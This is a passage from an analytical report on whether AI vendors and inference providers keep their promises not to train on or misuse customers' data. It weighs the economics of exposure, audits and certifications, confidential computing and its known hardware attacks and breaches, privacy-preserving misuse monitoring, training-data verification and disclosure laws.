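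On these numbers the lab stays honest, but the margin is too narrow to be reassuring. If half of any extra revenue is profit, secret training would pay once it raised the lab's $68 billion revenue by about 1.6%. Someone who thinks private files add almost nothing to a model will expect the lab to keep its promise, but someone who agrees with Stratechery about the value of real-world use could easily expect a larger gain.

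The lab's patience matters at least as much. With the discount factor of 0.54 from the race example, the expected loss falls to about $70 million, so the lab cheats even for a gain of $200 million.

The table omits two things that could keep the lab honest. The first is that evidence of training may last for years, in which case the patient lab's expected loss from breaking the promise once is about $3.7 billion. The second is legal penalties. The maximum European fine would add only about $120 million to the yearly expected loss of $540 million, because the fine has to be multiplied by the small chance of exposure. An order to delete a model that would cost $10 billion to replace would add $450 million.

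#### The consumer chatbot

A chatbot vendor has less to gain from cheating because most of its users already let it train on their chats, by choice or by default. If only one user in ten opts out, the chats of those who do would probably add little. But the vendor also has less to lose, because many users pay nothing and those who pay may not leave over a promise they never read. In the table, the expected loss is barely larger than the gain, so a slightly smaller loss or larger gain would make cheating profitable.

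#### The little-known inference provider

This provider would lose most of its trust rent if someone exposed it, since a router can remove the provider overnight. But it has little trust rent to lose, because it competes mainly on price and many of its customers have never heard of it. It can also close and reopen under another name. It has less to fear from lawsuits than a large lab does, since a company with $200,000 in the bank can't pay a $20 million judgment.

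A hypothetical small provider doesn't need to train a model to benefit from customers' prompts, because it can sell them to someone who does. Fewer journalists follow it than follow a large vendor, and a buyer who uses the prompts only for training won't try the passwords that researchers plant in them. The chance of exposure would have to rise from 2% to 27% to deter the provider from selling. Many small providers presumably keep their promises because their owners are honest or hope to become large, but customers can't count on fear of exposure to keep small providers honest.

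### When an employee gains and the company loses

Even if cheating would be a bad decision for the company, an employee may profit from it. Suppose a researcher will get a $500,000 bonus if the next model beats a competitor's, and can make sure it does by secretly adding customers' files to the training data. The researcher owns $20 million of the company's shares and would forfeit another $5 million if dismissed. If exposure led to dismissal and a 1% fall in the share price, the researcher would lose the $5 million plus $200,000 on the shares. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $260,000, about half the bonus.

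The company would be risking billions of dollars, but the researcher may also have sold the shares and moved to another lab by the time anyone notices. Teams can have a similar incentive when their budget or prestige depends on beating another team. Each member may also assume that someone else checked whether the team was allowed to use the data.

An employee may break a company's promise for reasons that have nothing to do with its business. According to the FTC, one Ring employee watched thousands of videos in 2017 from the cameras of at least 81 women, and many of the cameras were in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring gained nothing from this. A colleague reported it, but a supervisor at first dismissed her concern.

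A lab can discourage such conduct by restricting who can open customers' files and recording every use. It is more likely than outsiders to catch its own staff, because it holds the logs. But a thorough search might also uncover a violation in a model that already earns billions of dollars, and create a record that a court could demand. Managers who want to avoid this may decide not to search.

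## What audits and technical proofs can establish

Customers who don't want to rely only on a vendor's fear of exposure can ask for evidence that it keeps its promises. An outside auditor can examine its procedures, special hardware can show which software handles a prompt, and a verifier can repeat parts of a model's training. But none of these methods can yet fully settle whether anyone trained a model on a particular document, such as a manufacturer's supply contract.

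### What an auditor samples

Business customers often start by asking for a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm examines how a company protects customers' data. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which are routines such as having a manager approve every request to open a customer's files. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also checks a sample of records to see whether staff followed the controls over several months.

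Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor decides whether to include other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A promise not to train on customers' files could come under either. The auditor tests the promise only if the vendor has listed a relevant control, for example that engineers exclude business customers' files from training sets. Without such a control, a clean report is almost no evidence about training. Vendors normally share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, so a customer can ask for the report and check, but the public can't tell how many vendors list such a control.

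Even then, the test may be weak. Suppose a lab approved 250 datasets last year and five of them contained customers' contracts. An auditor who examines 25 datasets at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five, and must then recognise what is in it. If only one dataset contained contracts, the chance falls to 10%. If the engineers never registered the forbidden datasets, the chance is zero, because the auditor samples from the lab's own list. Auditors should check that such lists are complete, but to find an unregistered dataset they would have to search the lab's storage.

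ISO certificates are even less specific. For ISO 27001, a certification company checks whether a business has a proper system for managing information security. For ISO 42001, it checks the same for managing AI. StackPosture, which tracks vendors' certificates, listed OpenAI in June 2026 as holding ISO 42001 and a privacy certificate, ISO 27701. The same list included a security questionnaire that OpenAI had filled in itself, so customers need to check who did each assessment.

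A SOC 2 report can also leave out the vendor's subcontractors and assign some tasks to the customer. If a vendor forwards the manufacturer's contract to another inference provider, the vendor's clean report may not cover what happens to the contract there.

### Who checks the auditor?

An audit is itself a credence good, because the manufacturer can't tell from a clean report how carefully the auditor tested the controls. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers have little reason to write tough rules if they earn money for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

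Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied online trust seals, the badges that websites display to show that someone has approved their practices. He compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

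Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A seal should reassure customers only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

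TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered spam and spyware, which TRUSTe wasn't certifying, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. So the study shows that users were wrong to treat the seal as a general sign of honesty, but it is weaker evidence about how well TRUSTe enforced its own privacy rules.

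The paper also has more direct evidence about those rules. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004, it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users after promising not to.

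A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe's. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

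TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and Edelman suggests that later members benefited from the trust these companies had created. If users learn slowly, a certifier can keep profiting from a good reputation for years after it stops deserving it.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sold software for passing security audits, was selling fake audits. The company allegedly fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then approved. The normal process takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, but Delve promised results in days. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts Delve's prices as low as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package, far less than established auditors charge.

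The accusations against Delve rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. WeMoral reports that 493 of 494 were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions, and even the typing error, but not identical test results, since two companies' records should differ.

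The allegations against Delve remain unproven, but they have already led several clients to announce that they were moving to competitors, and the start-up investor Y Combinator to cut ties. WeMoral also mentions a class action. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the affair exposes a gap between what a report claims and what happens inside a vendor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on certificates may be liable if those certificates turn out to be flawed.

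If DeepDelver is right, hundreds of companies gave their customers worthless reports, and none of those customers noticed this from the reports. No Delve employee came forward by name. A data leak exposed the problem, as leaks and thefts had exposed several of the cloud companies' failures.

### How a computer proves which software it is running

A provider that controls its own servers can normally read every prompt, as *OpenPcc* (2026) notes. If it rents the servers, the cloud company that owns them can examine their memory too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both. It runs software in an isolated part of a computer, where the processor encrypts the memory so that the computer's operator can't read it.

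The customer also needs to know what is running inside the seal. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on a distant machine. If the manufacturer sent its contract to a service of this kind, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the source code of the software that will handle the contract, together with its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
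2. When the sealed machine starts, its processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has actually loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement containing this fingerprint and an encryption key. The matching decryption key never leaves the sealed part of the machine.
4. A verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. In the service that Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes, Intel does this instead of Cohere, the AI vendor.
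5. The manufacturer's own software compares the fingerprint in the statement with the published one. If they match, it encrypts the contract with the machine's key and sends it.

Apple has used a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of every approved version of the server software in a public log, and the phone won't send data to a server running software that isn't in the log. Apple therefore can't secretly direct one journalist's requests to a server with spying software. Researchers can inspect the published versions, but Apple also makes the chips, so users still have to trust its hardware.

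Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the published code copied every prompt to an ordinary disk, the signatures would be valid and the vendor could read a contract included in a prompt. Somebody has to study the code, and study it again after each update. Attestation also doesn't cover copies of the contract made elsewhere, which may be on an employee's laptop, on a router that received it unencrypted, or in a backup from before the vendor introduced the system.

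Within these limits, confidential computing is much better than an audit at supporting a lab's promise not to train on customer data. An auditor has to look for the contract among everything the lab has trained on. If the contract never leaves the sealed machine in readable form, the lab cannot train on it, and nobody needs to search the lab's datasets.

Sealed hardware adds a moderate burden. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, modern processors can seal a whole virtual machine, so developers no longer have to rewrite their software. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a reply, without relying on sealed hardware, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran 1,000 times slower, a five-second reply would take 83 minutes. Sealed systems are still difficult to engineer. Hazy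 Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private connection from a laptop to a model in the cloud, for which the Stanford team had to build its own prototype because no ready-made code protected the whole route.

Labs have their own reason to pay for these tools, since the same hardware can protect both their secrets and their customers'. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt them.

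### Attacks with physical access

Attestation depends on a secret signing key inside the chip. In 2025, researchers showed how to steal one from SGX, an older Intel technology. In the WireTap attack, they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption was deterministic, the same data at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted output, and they could work out the key from the patterns. Anyone with the key can make an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one.

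Phala, an inference provider that sells confidential computing, responded by dropping SGX for newer Intel and Nvidia technology. Within weeks, largely the same researchers demonstrated a similar attack, TEE.fail, on machines with newer DDR5 memory, including those using Intel's replacement for SGX.

These attacks require physical access to the machine. That rules out remote hackers but not the vendor, which may own the building and could open its own servers if it wanted to break its promise. Customers are better protected if a separate cloud company houses the machines, because the vendor would then need that company's help.

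They would also need proof of where a machine is. After the DDR5 attack, Phala said it was working with Intel and others on "Proof-of-Cloud", a way to verify a machine's physical location and reject any machine that has been moved. Large cloud companies could vouch for their own machines, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement of this kind for two common types of sealed machine. Google also builds part of the low-level software with private tools, so outsiders can't reproduce it and compare fingerprints.

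The software that checks attestations can be faulty too. Phala (2026) disclosed that one of its programs did not check the identity of the component that signs attestations, so it might have accepted one from an unauthorised source. The company fixed this and other flaws in January and February 2026.

### Sealed services that failed in practice

In October and November 2026, attackers got into two inference providers that sell confidential computing, without having to break the hardware in either case. The secrets planted in Moore's canary study exposed the breach at Phala. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker had come in through Phala's monitoring dashboard. An outside developer had reported similar problems before. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to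 75 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after November 11.

At the other provider, NEAR AI, the seal worked but the software inside it had a security flaw. The company had left some administrative functions without a password and relied on another program to block outsiders. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got past that program and ran malicious code.

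Outside reviewers had nearly prevented this. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of versions of the software since July. It reported the missing password in August but didn't notice the two flaws that made it dangerous. At a third company, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a fault that could let an insider read the model's replies.

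Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on, and of no rewards for finding flaws in it. Anyone can inspect the code, but that helps only if someone competent has enough time and a reason to do so. The manufacturer can't easily judge how good these volunteers are, just as it can't easily judge a conventional auditor.

### Two ways to monitor misuse without reading prompts

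The leading labs are starting to use some of these methods. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. Both are meant to detect misuse spread over many requests without letting the vendor's staff read those requests.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
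| Where stored prompts and replies sit | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this | On the customer's systems under ZDR. OpenAI is also developing storage on its own |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys for data it stores |
| What the vendor's software reads | A rolling window of the customer's traffic | Related prompts and replies |
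| What the vendor's staff receive | Nothing they need to review, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The type and severity of an alert, plus images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Who follows up | The customer's staff | The customer can investigate, but OpenAI decides whether to act against an account |
| Charges | No fee to Anthropic. The customer pays its cloud provider for storage and transfers | Not given in the August preview |

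Anthropic makes each of its protections optional, so a customer that forgets to choose one doesn't get it. Reviewing alerts may cost more than the storage. Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If a bank gets 20 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, that is five hours of work a day.

Under OpenAI's design, the vendor learns very little when something goes wrong. If an alert has one of 10 categories and one of four severity levels, it can take only 40 values, far too few to contain the prices in a supply contract. This protects the customer as long as the software sends nothing else.

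That condition is hard to check. To scan the data, the vendor's software has to unlock and read it, wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point and adds that neither company had published an independent audit of its design at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the first testers included Microsoft and Databricks, but that outsiders couldn't yet verify OpenAI's central claim. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) thought the design was entirely feasible and that verifying it was the hard part.

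Both systems also deal mainly with stored data. The manufacturer might keep every log in its own cloud account under its own keys, but the model still has to read the contract to answer. If this happens on an ordinary server, someone could copy the contract at that moment, and the customer's storage logs would not record it.

OpenAI has begun to address this with Private Inference, which runs the model inside attested, sealed hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a broader privacy programme on September 29 and began testing Private Inference on November 25. According to ifeng's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the product was still in alpha and had no published price, and Anthropic planned to release its safeguards in batches. Miller notes that both labs have published white papers on such techniques. White papers explain how a system should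 work, but they don't guarantee that it will, as the failure involving Phala's server showed.

Some of the remaining problems aren't cryptographic. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. If a vendor wrongly suspends a customer and none of the vendor's staff can read the flagged prompts, the customer may have to reveal them to prove its innocence.

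### Proving what a model trained on

A developer could also try to prove directly what went into its model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. It gives a third party fingerprints of the checkpoints and of the training data in the order it was used. The fingerprints don't reveal the data, but they will no longer match if the developer later changes the data or the checkpoints.

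A verifier later picks some stretches of training at random. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings. The verifier repeats the training and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. The two are rarely identical, because chips may round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to accept a close match. It must also check that the last checkpoint is the model the vendor sells.

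Suppose training cost $100 million and was divided into 1,000 stretches of equal length. Repeating 20 of them, chosen at random, would cost about $2 million. If the developer had lied about 100 stretches, the verifier would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of those. If the developer had used all the forbidden files in a single stretch, the chance of picking it would be 2%.

With this method, a developer can prove fairly easily that it used a particular file. The developer shows that the file was in the data it committed to, and the verifier repeats the part of training that used it. Choi and colleagues also found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier can often catch a developer that claims to have used data it left out.

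Proving that the developer used nothing else is much harder. A few extra files might change a checkpoint so little that the difference looks like rounding error. The developer could also have another model rewrite the manufacturer's contract as practice questions and list these as synthetic data. The verifier would repeat the training, get a perfect match and find no contract in the list. To rule this out, the verifier would have to trace where every item came from, including the training data of any earlier model that helped write it.

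The verifier would also see the lab's most valuable secrets and perhaps other people's private data. It could work inside sealed hardware, but this adds cost and brings back the problems described above. Choi and colleagues tested their method on models far smaller than today's commercial ones, so it isn't clear how well it would work for a leading lab.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 categories of information, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, but doesn't define how much detail is enough.

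PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) examined the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies listed broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, synthetic data, and data from users who could opt out, but named no datasets. A lab that had trained on the manufacturer's contract might have published almost the same summary.

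The European Union requires more disclosure under a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must name the large public datasets they used, list the websites from which they scraped the most data, and state whether they trained on users' prompts or on data from their other services. That last question is much closer to the manufacturer's concern, but a lab that trains on consumer chats can truthfully answer yes without disclosing whether it also trains on business customers' data.

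Neither law requires an outsider to check the summary before publication. The laws probably help customers mainly because a developer that lies in a required disclosure gives regulators a specific false statement to pursue. Writing the summary costs the developer much less than an audit of its data would, which may be why the summary establishes so little.

### Random checks and the reputation of auditors

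Inspections can be useful even if they are rare and miss many violations. For the hypothetical large lab, a 5% yearly chance of exposure meant an expected loss of $540 million from a year of secret training. If there were also a 10% chance each year of a surprise inspection, and an inspector would find secret training half the time, the chance of exposure would rise to almost 10% and the expected loss to about $1.05 billion. The lab would then have to gain almost twice as much to make cheating worthwhile.

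The little-known inference provider needed a 27% chance of exposure to stay honest but faced only a 2% chance. Closing that gap would take an inspection of the same quality about every second year. If each inspection cost $100,000, the provider would spend an average of $50,000 a year, or 5% of its $1 million trust rent, which seems affordable.

Inspections have this effect only if customers learn the results. A report that only the vendor sees hardly changes p. The dates also need to be unpredictable, since a lab that knows when the auditor is coming can hide violations first. Published results would help honest vendors too. LinkedIn persuaded one customer's lawyers that it hadn't trained on private messages, but an independent inspector's published report could have reassured everyone else.

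All this assumes that the auditor does the job properly. An auditor also has a reputation to lose, so the honesty condition applies to it too, but its chance of exposure is usually even lower than the vendor's. If the auditor skips the difficult checks and the lab is honest, no scandal exposes the omission. Suppose one lab in ten cheats, and cheating has a 5% chance of coming to light each year. A careless audit then has only a 0.5% chance of being exposed each year.

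If an audit firm had a trust rent of $5 million and would lose half of it when caught skipping checks, its expected loss from skipping them would be about $110,000 with a discount factor of 0.9. It would therefore skip them if doing so saved $200,000. But if a second firm repeated a random 5% of its audits each year and always noticed skipped checks, the expected loss would rise to about $1.2 million. A repeat audit can expose an auditor's careless work even when the lab is honest, so exposure doesn't depend on a scandal.

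TRUSTe's history suggests that a certifier can be careless for years. In 2014, the FTC alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised to make of certified websites between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle and stayed in business.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

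Customers of AI vendors could copy most of the Gujarat arrangement. A group of banks, or a router such as OpenRouter, could choose the auditors, pay them and order the repeat checks. The measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney, but a second auditor at an AI lab who receives the same incomplete list of datasets as the first will miss the same violation.
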